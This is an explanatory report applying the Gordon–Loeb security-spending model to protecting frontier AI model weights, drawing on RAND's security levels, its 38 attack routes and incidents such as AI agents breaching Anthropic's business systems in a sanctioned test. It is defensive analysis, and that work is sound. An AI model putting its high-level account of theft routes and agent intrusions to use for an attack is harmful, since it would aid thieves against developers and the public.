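# The Gordon–Loeb Limit on Security Spending and the Protection of Frontier AI Model Weights

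## What the 37 percent rule says and what model weights are

Every company that trains frontier AI models, those at least as capable as the best of their day, has to decide how much more to spend on protecting the models' weights from theft. Weights are the learned numbers that encode a model's capabilities. Anyone who copies them and has the chips to run them can use the model.

The Gordon–Loeb model is economists' standard tool for deciding how much a firm should spend to protect a given body of information. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) concluded that, under certain assumptions, the best amount is at most 1/e, about 37 percent, of the loss the firm expects if it spends nothing more (e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718). *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) ranks it as the most prominent traditional model of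 optimal security spending. Nobody seems to have published an application of it to model weights.

In December 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of five levels of protection, which is probably enough against criminals but too little against skilled hackers working for a government. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said that doing more would involve isolating systems from outside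 networks, controlling suppliers more tightly, and reducing employees' access. Those measures could also slow model development, a loss that the security budget doesn't include. The Gordon–Loeb model is supposed to determine how much more spending is worthwhile.

### The model in words and symbols

Gordon and Loeb start with a firm that has one "information set" to protect, such as a customer list or a strategic plan. The threat probability, t, is the chance that somebody attacks it. The vulnerability, v, is the chance that the attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security. The loss, λ, is the monetary cost of a successful breach. Because t is fixed in the model, Gordon and Loeb combine it with λ into the potential loss, L = tλ. The expected loss is then vL.

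The firm then chooses an amount z to spend on additional security. The breach probability function, S(z, v), gives the chance that an attack succeeds after the firm has spent z. With no extra spending nothing changes, so S(0, v) = v. With some, the expected loss falls from vL to S(z, v)L, and the firm's net gain is

[v − S(z, v)]L − z

The best z makes this as large as possible. At that point, one more dollar of security reduces expected loss by exactly one dollar.

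For example, suppose a breach would cost a firm $800,000 and the chance of an attempt is one half, so L is $400,000. If half of attempts would succeed (v = 0.5), the expected loss is $200,000. One of the simplest functions in the 2002 paper, S = v/(αz + 1), gives the chance that an attempt succeeds after the firm spends z on security. With α = 0.00001, the first $100,000 halves that chance, and the best amount to spend is $41,421. (Gordon and Loeb give the same calculation in a footnote, where v appears as 0.52, but the arithmetic fits 0.5.) Spending that amount lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds from 50 to about 35 percent and the expected loss to about $141,000. Security and the remaining expected loss then total about $183,000, compared with $200,000 if the firm spends nothing.

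Some later accounts define v and L differently. In *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a plainer restatement of the model for managers, v is the chance of a breach under current conditions and L is the full cost of the breach, so the probability of a threat is part of v instead of L. The product vL is the same, but anyone who takes v from one account and L from the other will count the threat twice or leave it out.

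### What the bound limits

Writing z* for the best value of z, the bound is

z* ≤ vL/e

Gordon and Loeb proved the 37 percent rule for two families of breach functions. *Investing in Cybersecurity* recounts that mathematicians later extended it to a much larger set, and that other researchers found functions for which it fails.

The z in this formula is additional spending. Gordon and Loeb say that the result "critically depends" on the firm already having some security in place, such as access controls and an IT officer who spends some time on it, so that new measures carry no start-up cost. People who borrow the rule tend to drop this condition. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, applies the rule to the control of AI agents. It concludes that the budget for human review, circuit breakers, record-keeping "and the rest" should not exceed a third of the expected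 harm, and that a programme that spends more is over-insuring. A third is less than 37 percent, so a programme at 35 percent could be exactly right. More seriously, it turns a cap on additional spending into a cap on the whole programme. Suppose a firm already spends $10 million a year on security and still faces an expected loss of $20 million. The bound allows it to add up to about $7.4 million, which would bring its total to about $17.4 million, or 87 percent of that expected loss.

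The 37 percent is also a share of the expected loss, not the potential loss. In the small example, the ceiling is 37 percent of $200,000, or about $73,600. Applying the percentage to the potential loss would give $147,000, and applying it to the full cost of a breach would give $294,000, which is more than the firm's entire expected loss. Gordon and Loeb wrote that security vendors will naturally talk about huge potential losses, while expected losses are typically an order of magnitude smaller. Focusing on potential losses is also tempting with model weights, where the potential losses people describe are enormous and the probabilities are mostly guesses.

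Finally, the bound is a ceiling, and a firm that treats it as a target will usually overspend. If the firm in the example spent the full $73,600, its net gain would be about $11,000, compared with $17,000 if it spent $41,421. With that breach function, the best amount to spend is never more than 25 percent of expected loss. Sometimes the best additional spending is zero. In the second of the two families, very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that a firm does better to spend nothing more on it. With L at $400,000 and α again at 0.00001, Gordon and Loeb find that spending makes sense only when v lies between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. Their example of information not worth protecting is a plan, already known to too many people, to sell part of a business.

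### What a thief gets by copying weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), defines weights as all the parameters that a model learns in training. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes them as massive matrices that mostly sit in data centres full of high-performance AI chips, though some copies were still on researchers' own hardware. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which RAND thinks makes copying them easier to notice or block than the theft of a smaller secret, such as the model's design, which an engineer can memorise.

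A thief who copies the weights leaves the developer's copy intact, so the developer can keep selling access to the model. *Investing in Cybersecurity* equates the potential loss, λ, with the value of the information, which is reasonable when a breach destroys that value. The theft of weights is closer to another of Gordon and Loeb's cases, in which strategic information reaches competitors. The developer loses whatever it could earn or prevent only while nobody else had the model. Recovering the stolen file doesn't restore that position, because there may be other copies. By 2024, RAND knew of one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked permanently.

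The thief skips nearly everything that made the model expensive: the training data, the computing power for training and the research behind it. According to RAND, the thief still needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and computing power to run the model. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word), so a thief who wants answers to a few thousand questions would spend very little. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that people can run openly released weights on their own machines or on rented cloud computers, where the developer is less able to monitor what they do, and the same is true of stolen weights.

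Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. He allows a possible exception for an unreleased model that beat everything on the market for its price. The size of the loss therefore depends a good deal on who the thief is and how many chips that thief has, and λ accounts for neither.

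Gordon and Loeb mention, half in jest, that information would be completely safe on a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, but nobody could use it there. AI developers face a milder version of this problem. Customers expect a commercial model to answer over the internet at any hour, and RAND treats this as a basic constraint on how far a developer can isolate the weights.

### RAND's five levels

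The five-level scale in the news about OpenAI and Anthropic also comes from RAND's report. The report sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each as the protection a system needs against the class with the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the class definitions and relabels the levels for weights as WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from a second scale for research secrets.

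| Level | Attacks the system should stop | Rough size of one such attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts and untargeted mass attacks (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with less money and far more access |
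| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies (OC4) | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades |

The dollar figures are the attacker's budget for a single operation and do not directly measure the price of defence. Systems at SL1 to SL4 are defined as ones that "can likely thwart" their attackers, whereas SL5, the highest level, requires only that somebody "could plausibly" make that claim. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible at the time and thought that developing the missing measures might take about five years.

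RAND does not tell developers which security level to choose, but says the choice depends on what the AI model can do, whether its capabilities threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether people can already get similar capabilities elsewhere. The Gordon–Loeb model was built for this kind of choice. In its terms, moving from SL3 to SL4 means spending an amount z to lower the chance that an OC4 attack succeeds, and the move is worthwhile if it reduces expected loss by more than z.

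### The assumptions

Whether the 37 percent limit applies to that calculation depends on what the model takes for granted.

1. Returns to security are smooth and diminishing. Any extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach, each dollar lowers it by less than the one before, and no finite sum brings it to zero. Gordon and Loeb concede that firms often have to buy security in large pieces. They defend the smooth curve as an approximation, on the grounds that firms can often split up the payments, and can later dismiss staff or resell equipment.

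2. The threat is fixed. Spending changes v and never t, there is only one threat, and attackers do not alter their plans when the defence improves. Gordon and Loeb note an exception: if each employee with access counts as a threat, then restricting access lowers t. RAND's advice to reduce the number of people with access to weights is a measure of exactly this sort.

3. The loss is finite and the firm can put a number on it. Gordon and Loeb admit that there is "no simple procedure" for finding the probabilities, and that estimating a huge loss is also a problem.

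4. The firm is risk-neutral, which means that it cares only about expected value. Such a firm sees no difference between an even chance of gaining $200,000 or losing $100,000 and an even chance of gaining $40,000 or $60,000, since both average $50,000. A firm that dislikes risk would spend more on security than the model advises.

5. The firm counts only its own loss. Harm to customers, to other companies or to the public enters λ only if it comes back to the firm as a cost.

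6. Everything happens in a single period. The firm spends, the attack comes or doesn't, and the loss falls, all at one instant. The model has no room for a lead over competitors that shrinks month by month.

Gordon and Loeb assume that the loss λ stays below some very large number. They write that their model is therefore "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets" or other cases where a loss could be catastrophic. They argue that it is unrealistic to assume anyone would be risk-neutral about a loss of that size.

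Model weights have features of both sides of this boundary. They are private property that earns a company revenue, and a theft would partly mean lost sales, the kind of loss the Gordon–Loeb model was designed for. But RAND also cites the security of the broader public as a reason to protect them, and the top two levels of its security scale exist because governments may try to steal them. The rest of this report examines how far weights fall under the 2002 exclusion and how much of the 37 percent rule still holds if they do.

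## Where the 37 percent comes from and when it fails

The 37 percent limit depends on how quickly the probability of a breach, S(z, v), falls as the firm spends more on security. For some functions, the optimal additional spending stays below 37 percent of the expected loss, but for others that look just as plausible on a graph, it reaches half of the expected loss or nearly all of it. Nobody seems to have measured the function for model weights.

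### The last dollar

Gordon and Loeb assume three things about S. The vulnerability stays at v if the firm spends nothing. Information that nobody can breach stays that way whatever the firm spends. Finally, spending has diminishing returns, although enough of it brings the chance of a breach as close to zero as the firm likes.

The firm's net gain, [v − S(z, v)]L − z, is largest when one more dollar cuts expected loss by exactly one dollar. In symbols,

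−S′(z*, v)L = 1

S′ is the slope of S with respect to z, so −S′ is how much one more dollar lowers the chance of a breach. If the first dollar reduces the expected loss by less than a dollar, the firm should spend nothing.

These conditions alone imply that the best spending rises with L, since a larger loss makes every cut in the probability worth more. They also imply that it stays below vL, the expected loss, because security can't save more than that. This only caps spending at 100 percent of the expected loss. To lower the cap to 37 percent, Gordon and Loeb had to choose particular functions.

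### Gordon and Loeb's two families

They call the families class I and class II. Class I is

S = v/(αz + 1)^β, with α > 0 and β ≥ 1

Both α and β measure how productive security spending is: the larger they are, the faster the risk falls. Setting the saving from the last dollar equal to one dollar gives

z* = [(αβvL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1]/α

as long as αβvL is greater than 1. Otherwise the best spending is zero.

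In the example from the 2002 paper, L is $400,000, α is 0.00001 and β is 1, so the formula for optimal spending simplifies to $100,000 × (√(4v) − 1). At v = 0.5, this gives the $41,421 from the earlier example, or 20.7 percent of the expected loss. At v = 0.25 or below, optimal spending is zero. If every attack would succeed (v = 1), it is $100,000, or 25 percent of the expected loss, the maximum for this function.

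For other values of β, Gordon and Loeb show that the largest possible share is

(β/(β+1))^(β+1)

This is 25 percent at β = 1, about 30 percent at β = 2 and 35 percent at β = 10. As β increases, it rises towards 1/e but never reaches it.

Most firms with a class I function would be well below even these figures. If α stays at 0.00001, β at 1 and v at 0.5, but the potential loss is a hundred times larger, at $40 million, the best amount to spend rises about 32-fold to $1.31 million, which is only 6.6 percent of the expected loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity* uses the example of an invented appliance manufacturer with twenty sets of information to protect. The most the company spends on any set is $4 million, even though one has an expected loss of $60 million. When the loss is very large and security is reasonably productive, the ceiling can be many times the right amount.

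Class II is

S = v^(αz+1)

This is exponential decay in disguise. Each dollar removes the same proportion of whatever risk remains, and that proportion is r = α·ln(1/v). The function is then S = v·e^(−rz), and the best spending is

z* = ln(rvL)/r

if rvL is greater than 1, and zero if not. As a share of expected loss this is ln(x)/x, where x stands for rvL. The share is largest when x = e, and there it equals 1/e. So the 37 percent comes out of class II directly, while class I only approaches it.

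The rate r depends on v, and this is what makes very vulnerable information so expensive to protect in class II. At v = 0.9, a dollar removes less than a sixth of the proportion it removes at v = 0.5. In the $400,000 example the first dollar would save only 38 cents, so the firm shouldn't spend it. At v = 0.05 the rate is high but there is little risk left to remove, and the first dollar saves 60 cents. The two families therefore give very different advice about the same asset:

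| Vulnerability | Expected loss | Best spending, class I (β = 1) | Best spending, class II |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $20,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.25 | $100,000 | $0 | $23,562 |
| 0.5 | $200,000 | $41,421 | $47,123 |
| 0.75 | $300,000 | $73,205 | $0 |
| 0.9 | $360,000 | $89,737 | $0 |

Every entry is within the 37 percent bound, but a firm that knew only the bound could not tell whether to spend $89,737 or nothing. Weights may well belong in the bottom rows if the attacker is a capable state, since RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet build a defence against the top state operations. But the zeros depend on the size of the loss. With a potential loss of $40 million and v = 0.99, the optimal spending under class II is about $13.7 million, or 35 percent of the expected loss. Class II is therefore a poor reason to give up on protecting a very valuable asset because its current protection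 is bad.

In class II, an attack that is certain to succeed without further spending (v = 1) stays certain however much the firm spends. Willemson, in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2010), argues that no actual threat behaves like this. He also points out that the original conditions allow a function in which the same spending cuts one attack's chance of success from 100 percent to 5 percent, but another's only from 50 percent to 25 percent. To rule this out, he proposes a fourth condition: if two assets get the same spending, the one that started out more vulnerable must stay more vulnerable. The share of expected loss that a firm should spend depends on how S changes with z, and the new condition does not restrict that.

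### Why the bound holds for log-convex functions

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37 percent ceiling applies to every function that meets their conditions, and it does not. Lelarge (2012) proved in *Coordination in Network Security Games* that the ceiling holds under the stronger condition that S is log-convex, and Yuliy Baryshnikov reached the same result independently.

A function is log-convex if its logarithm is convex. For security, this means that each further dollar cuts the remaining risk by at most the same proportion as the dollar before. This is a stronger condition than diminishing returns. Suppose the first million dollars lowers the chance of a breach from 50 to 40 percent and the second lowers it to 31. Returns are diminishing, because the first million removes ten percentage points and the second removes nine. But the first million removes 20 percent of the remaining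 risk and the second removes 22.5 percent, so the function isn't log-convex.

The proof is short. Write S* for the chance that an attack succeeds once the firm has spent the best amount, z*.

1. The slope of ln S is S′/S. At the best amount S′ = −1/L, so the slope of ln S there is −1/(LS*).

2. A convex curve never dips below its tangent. Follow the tangent at z* back to z = 0, where S equals v, and the curve must be at least as high: ln v ≥ ln S* + z*/(LS*).

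3. Rearranging this gives z* ≤ LS*·ln(v/S*).

4. S* could be anything between 0 and v, so take the value that makes the right-hand side largest. That value is S* = v/e, and the right-hand side is then vL/e.

Suppose a firm's best spending is $100,000, which leaves it with an expected loss of $10,000. The last dollar spent reduced the expected loss by one dollar, or one ten-thousandth of what remained. If S is log-convex, each earlier dollar removed at least that proportion of the loss remaining at the time. A hundred thousand such reductions shrink a loss by a factor of at least e^10, or about 22,000, so the firm must have started with an expected loss of at least $220 million. If the remaining loss is $100,000 instead, the same reasoning gives a starting loss of at least $271,828. No other remaining loss gives a lower figure, so the $100,000 is at most about 37 percent of the starting loss.

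A firm at the ceiling spends 37 percent of its original expected loss on security and still expects to lose another 37 percent, so its total expected cost is only 26 percent lower than if it had done nothing.

Lelarge's proof also covers functions with kinks, and it doesn't assume that enough spending would bring the risk close to zero. Gordon and Loeb had already noted that their result holds even if some of the risk would remain no matter how much the firm spent. The limit is then lower, because the 37 percent applies only to the risk that the firm can remove. For example, if L is $400,000 and the firm can't remove 20 percentage points of a 50 percent vulnerability, the most it should spend falls from about $73,600 to about $44,100.

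### Why security might be log-convex

Lelarge gives a reason to expect log-convexity, in a model where a firm chooses from a list of independent protections, each with a price. An attacker has to get past every protection the firm buys, so each one multiplies the chance of a successful attack by some fraction. A sensible firm first buys whichever protection gives the largest proportional cut in that chance per dollar.

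Suppose three measures each halve the risk and cost $10,000, $20,000 and $50,000. If the expected loss is $200,000 and the firm buys the cheapest first, they save $100,000, $50,000 and $25,000. The third costs more than it saves, so the firm should buy only the first two, spending $30,000, or 15 percent of its expected loss. Each successive halving costs more because the firm buys the cheapest first, a pattern called log-convexity.

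The argument relies on two simplifications. The first is that Lelarge lets the firm buy fractions of a measure, which smooths the curve. In reality a firm buys whole measures, and finding the best set for a given budget is a knapsack problem, the problem of fitting the most valuable items into a limited space. The second, more doubtful simplification is that the measures are independent. Two locked doors, one behind the other, come close to this if the locks are different, but two doors side by side don't, because locking only one hardly slows a thief who can walk through the other.

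Baryshnikov presented his version at a 2012 workshop. According to the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper's running account of the meeting, *Workshop on the Economics of Information Security 2012* (2012), he tied the result to the Lyapunov convexity theorem. Roughly, the theorem states that if a large collection of tiny pieces each has several quantities attached, the totals a person can reach by choosing some of the pieces form a convex set. For security, the pieces would be small protective measures, and the quantities would be each measure's cost and its effect on the logarithm of the risk. The best available combinations then form a log-convex curve. Dividing the measures finely removes the knapsack problem, but, as in Lelarge's argument, the logarithms add up only if the measures work independently.

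### Functions that break the bound

The bound fails most easily when the effects of security measures add up instead of multiplying. Suppose a firm with an expected loss of $200,000 can buy ten measures at $15,000 each, and each one stops a different tenth of the attacks that would have succeeded. Each measure cuts the expected loss by $20,000, so the firm should buy all ten for $150,000, or 75 percent of its original expected loss. Each measure removes the same amount of risk, but a larger share of what remains than the one before. The first removes 10 percent of the remaining risk, the ninth removes half, and the tenth removes all of it.

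Baryshnikov presented a smoother form of this at the 2012 workshop. According to Light Blue Touchpaper, his function was a slightly rounded version of the straight line 1 − z, and the optimal spending could be arbitrarily close to the entire expected loss.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* misleadingly attributes the 37 percent finding to the assumption that the benefits of security increase at a decreasing rate. It defends that assumption on the grounds that rational managers take the most rewarding opportunities first. They probably do, but that guarantees only that each dollar saves no more than the one before it. The ten measures above meet that condition, and the best spending on them is twice the supposed maximum.

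The published counterexample with the most detail is by Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006). He starts from the observation that a firm can remove some threats completely. (In a footnote he suggests, for an attack by one particular person, hiring a hit man.) Let b be the price of perfect security. His function is

S = v(1 − z/b)^k for z below b, and zero from b onwards

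The larger k is, the more of the benefit comes from early spending. If k = 3, the expected loss is $200,000 and perfect security costs $266,667, then the best amount to spend is $88,889, or 44 percent of the expected loss. For a given k, the largest optimal share in this family is ((k−1)/k)^(k−1), which approaches 50 percent as k falls towards 2.

This function violates the original conditions, which don't allow any finite sum to bring the risk to zero. Willemson fixes this by keeping the curve as it is up to some point beyond the best amount to spend, then attaching a tail that keeps falling without ever reaching zero. The best amount stays the same because the new tail doesn't affect it.

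He also showed that the share approaches 100 percent as k falls from 2 towards 1. This result fits the original model, although he thought it required relaxing the model slightly. Gordon and Loeb require the slope of S to change smoothly, and for k below 2 his function breaks that rule at z = b. He argued that the rule had no economic justification, but he didn't need to drop it, because his replacement tail cuts off the only part of the curve that breaks it. Baryshnikov's rounded line confirms that a function can be smooth, have diminishing returns and still justify spending almost the whole expected loss.

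All of these functions fit on one scale. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) writes log-convexity as a condition on a ratio,

S″S/(S′)² ≥ 1

where S″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Ordinary diminishing returns require only that the ratio is above zero. For each function in the families so far the ratio is constant. It is 1 + 1/β in class I, exactly 1 in class II, and (k−1)/k in Willemson's family. If R is the ratio, the formulas for the largest share turn out to be the same formula, R^(R/(1−R)), with 1/e as its value at R = 1.

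| Ratio R | Function | Largest share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Class I, β = 1 | 25% |
| 1.5 | Class I, β = 2 | 30% |
| 1 | Class II | 37% |
| 0.67 | Willemson, k = 3 | 44% |
| 0.5 | Willemson, k = 2 | 50% |
| 0.09 | Willemson, k = 1.1 | 79% |

The tangent argument works across this whole scale if a power of S replaces its logarithm. If a firm's ratio never falls below R, the firm should never spend more than the share in that row. The ceiling therefore rises gradually as S departs from log-convexity. A firm that could show its ratio stays above one half would still have a ceiling of 50 percent.

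### Security that does little at first

Willemson credits the first counterexamples to Kjell Hausken, whose 2006 paper tried several other shapes for S, some of them without diminishing returns. One of Hausken's functions is logistic, which means that the risk falls slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. As Willemson gives it in the 2010 paper (with c here in place of one of his Greek letters), the function is

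S = v/(1 + c(e^(φz) − 1))

If c is 1, this is exponential decay. If c is less than 1, each dollar removes a larger proportion of the remaining risk than the one before, at every level of spending, so the function is never log-convex. If c is below one half, the absolute reduction in risk from each dollar also increases at first.

As an illustration, suppose L is still $400,000 and v is still 0.5, while c is 0.001 and φ is 0.0001. The first $50,000 lowers the chance of a breach from 50 to 44 percent, and the next $50,000 lowers it to 2 percent. The best amount to spend is about $98,000, or 49 percent of the expected loss.

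A firm with this kind of function could easily go wrong by looking only at the next dollar. The first dollar saves 2 cents, so the firm may decide not to spend it. One more dollar saves exactly one dollar at two levels of spending, about $40,000 and $98,000. The higher level is the best one. The lower is worse than any level near it, because each dollar up to that point has saved less than a dollar, and the firm would be about $30,000 better off if it had spent nothing.

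The optimal budget can also jump after a small change in v. If v is 0.25, the expected loss is $100,000 and the firm should spend nothing. If v is 0.26, the expected loss is $104,000 and the firm should spend about $90,000, or 87 percent of that loss. An error of one percentage point in estimating vulnerability could therefore change the right budget from zero to more than twice what the 37 percent rule allows.

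Log-convexity is sufficient for the bound, but not necessary. Take Willemson's function with k = 3 again, but suppose that perfect security costs $500,000 instead of $266,667. The function still isn't log-convex, yet the best spending is now about $43,600, or 22 percent of the $200,000 expected loss. So if a firm finds that its security isn't log-convex, the 37 percent ceiling might not apply, but that alone doesn't show that the firm should spend more than 37 percent.

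### What a firm has to know first

The proof uses only the part of the curve between today's level of protection and the best level. To apply the bound, a firm therefore needs some idea of whether later spending in that range removes a smaller proportion of the remaining risk than earlier spending.

There is little evidence on this for any kind of information. Willemson discusses a study by Hideyuki Tanaka and Kanta Matsuura, who reported support for class II from data on computer viruses spread by email. He points out that they compared class II only with class I, and that they tested the ratio between the risks at two levels of spending, which many different functions could match. He concludes that researchers need more data before they can favour any family.

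At the 2012 workshop, a speaker named Neuhaus went further and argued that the standard assumption of a smooth curve has little to do with the real world. He had studied 292 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's software, 66 in the Apache web server and 21 in Apache Tomcat. The rate of fixing peaked after a few years in all three projects, then fell substantially for Mozilla, fell in a sawtooth pattern for the web server, and didn't fall for Tomcat. That is a reason to distrust smooth curves, but a rate of fixing bugs isn't a probability of a breach, so his figures can't show whether S is log-convex.

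Even z, the amount spent on security, can be hard to measure. Thomas Nowey told the same workshop that it is hard to add up the costs of buying a firewall, running it and training people to use it, and that some of its benefits have nothing to do with security. AI developers have the same difficulty. A system that controls which employees can open which files protects weights, but the company would want one anyway, so it is unclear how much of its cost to count in z.

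The firm also needs to know that its new measures carry no large start-up cost, because such a cost would push total spending above the ceiling, and that it can buy security in small amounts. In *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System*, Kanai and Matsuura (2026) find that the second assumption is a poor match for Japan's planned scheme of three security ranks.

A rough test of log-convexity needs three estimates for each type of attacker: the chance of success now, after a first round of spending, and after a second. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer considers spending $50 million and then another $100 million. Against a criminal gang, the chance that an attack succeeds falls from 40 percent to 10 and then to 5. The first round removes 75 percent of the risk. The second removes half of what is left, or 29 percent of the remaining risk for each $50 million,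 so the proportion falls as the bound requires. Against a state intelligence agency, the chance falls from 90 percent to 80 and then to 20. The first round removes 11 percent of the risk and the second removes 50 percent of the remaining risk for each $50 million, so the proportion rises.

The same purchases pass the test for the gang and fail it for the agency. Failing proves that S is not log-convex, but passing doesn't prove that it is, since the curve could still violate the condition between the three points. RAND doesn't give a price for reaching each of its five levels or a probability that an attack would then succeed, so the developer would have to estimate both to run even this test.

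## Estimating the chance that weights are stolen

A developer that wants to use the Gordon–Loeb formula has to estimate how often somebody tries to steal its weights, how likely an attempt is to succeed today, and how much another dollar of security spending would lower that likelihood. News coverage often conflates these. A headline that a company is "highly vulnerable" is about the likelihood of success. The same company might face few serious attempts, or might have no affordable way to become less vulnerable. There is some public evidence on how likely attempts are to succeed, less on how often they occur, and almost none on how much additional spending reduces the risk of success.

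### How often somebody tries

The original model allows for at most one attack, but a frontier developer may well face several attempts a year. If ten independent attempts each have a 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one theft in the year is 40 percent. Halving the chance per attempt lowers the yearly chance to 22 percent.

When defences are weak, the same improvement reduces the yearly risk much less. With ten attempts a year, halving the chance of success per attempt from 50 to 25 percent lowers the yearly risk only from 99.9 to 94 percent, and halving the chance again to 12.5 percent lowers the yearly risk to 74 percent. If each halving costs the same, the yearly risk isn't log-convex in spending, even though the risk per attempt is.

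States can make many attempts. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. These figures cover every kind of target, so they don't show how many operations are aimed at AI developers. RAND also warns that the price of an attack is a poor guide to whether a state could carry it out, because a state that has already paid for its tools can reuse them for much less.

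Outsiders rarely learn both how many attacks were attempted and how many succeeded. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Reveals it Detected and Stymied a Recent Cyber Breach* describes a partial exception. In 2025 a group that Anthropic believes to be Chinese and state-sponsored used the company's Claude Code tool against roughly 30 targets and got into a small number of them. If it got into three, the success rate was 10 percent. But Anthropic could count the targets only because the attackers were using its own product, and a success rate across 30 assorted organisations doesn't measure the chance of stealing a frontier developer's weights.

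### RAND's ratings of 38 routes

The most detailed public evidence on the chance of success is in RAND's 2024 report. The researchers listed 38 routes that could bring a thief closer to a developer's weights, from deceiving employees to a military takeover, and rated each route for the five classes of attacker. A rating of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, and each further point adds another 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 percent. Counting the ratings gives this picture:

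| Attacker class | Routes with at most a 20% chance | Routes with more than a 60% chance | Routes with more than an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | 23 | 2 | 0 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | 9 | 13 | 2 |
| OC4: standard state operations | 1 | 18 | 9 |
| OC5: top-priority state operations | 0 | 29 | 20 |

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government information security specialists, six industry security experts, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two insider threat specialists. Most commented on fewer than half of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of scores, so the published ratings are a rough "center of mass" of opinion, not true averages. The experts agreed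 much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, so the ratings are least certain for the most dangerous attackers.

Each rating is for a single operation against a hypothetical average technology company with only SL1 protection. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. The bottom row is therefore not the chance that a determined state steals the weights this year. The ratings also take account of whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, which belongs partly to t, so a developer that multiplied them by its own estimate of t would count some of the threat twice. RAND is also inconsistent about which attacker it is rating. A note under the ratings refers to an arbitrary member of each class, while the accompanying explanation refers to the most capable one.

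There is also no simple way to combine the ratings. Suppose four routes each have an independent 70 percent chance of working. A thief who has to complete all four in turn succeeds 24 percent of the time, while a thief who needs only one succeeds 99 percent of the time. RAND's ratings don't include the skill of chaining routes together.

RAND used the scores only to decide which defences each security level should include. If a route scores above 1 for some class of attacker, the matching level should include a defence against it. To set a budget, a developer would instead have to ask its experts for the chance that a given class of attacker copies a particular model's weights in the next twelve months, both with today's defences and with a specified set of improvements.

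### The levels developers have reached

Assessments of security levels at least concern actual developers. In *Security*, a FAR.AI talk from May 2025, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that the most advanced were perhaps starting on some of SL4, and that some were at a much lower level. She co-leads a task force of about 40 people that aims to make SL5 possible for American developers within three years, so she has reason to know, but she stressed that this was her own estimate and that nobody states the levels publicly.

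Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures that the lower levels require, although they were discussing research secrets, not weights. The most recent public assessment, which the Financial Times reported in December 2026, put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. That is roughly where Thiergart had put most developers a year and a half earlier. She and the later assessors may have used different evidence, so the similar ratings don't prove that security hadn't improved.

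Even a reliable assessment would give only a loose bound on v. If "likely" in the definition of SL3 means two times in three (a guess), v is at most one third against a crime syndicate. SL3 sets no limit on v against an intelligence agency, so v could be 40 percent or 95 percent.

### What the known incidents show

The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took private information about its technology. It also says that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began. Thiergart cites an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. None of these cases is a theft of weights, but they show that v isn't close to zero for information held by leading technology companies, or for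 unauthorised use of a model.

The October 2026 intrusion into Anthropic's business systems is more informative, because both sides have described it. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral, a months-old security startup, tested Anthropic's defences under the company's programme for outside researchers. Cathedral says its AI agents took less than 12 hours to get in through other companies' sales, HR and IT software. The agents reached pay details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered a limited set of systems, but said they never reached weights, source code or customers' conversations. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

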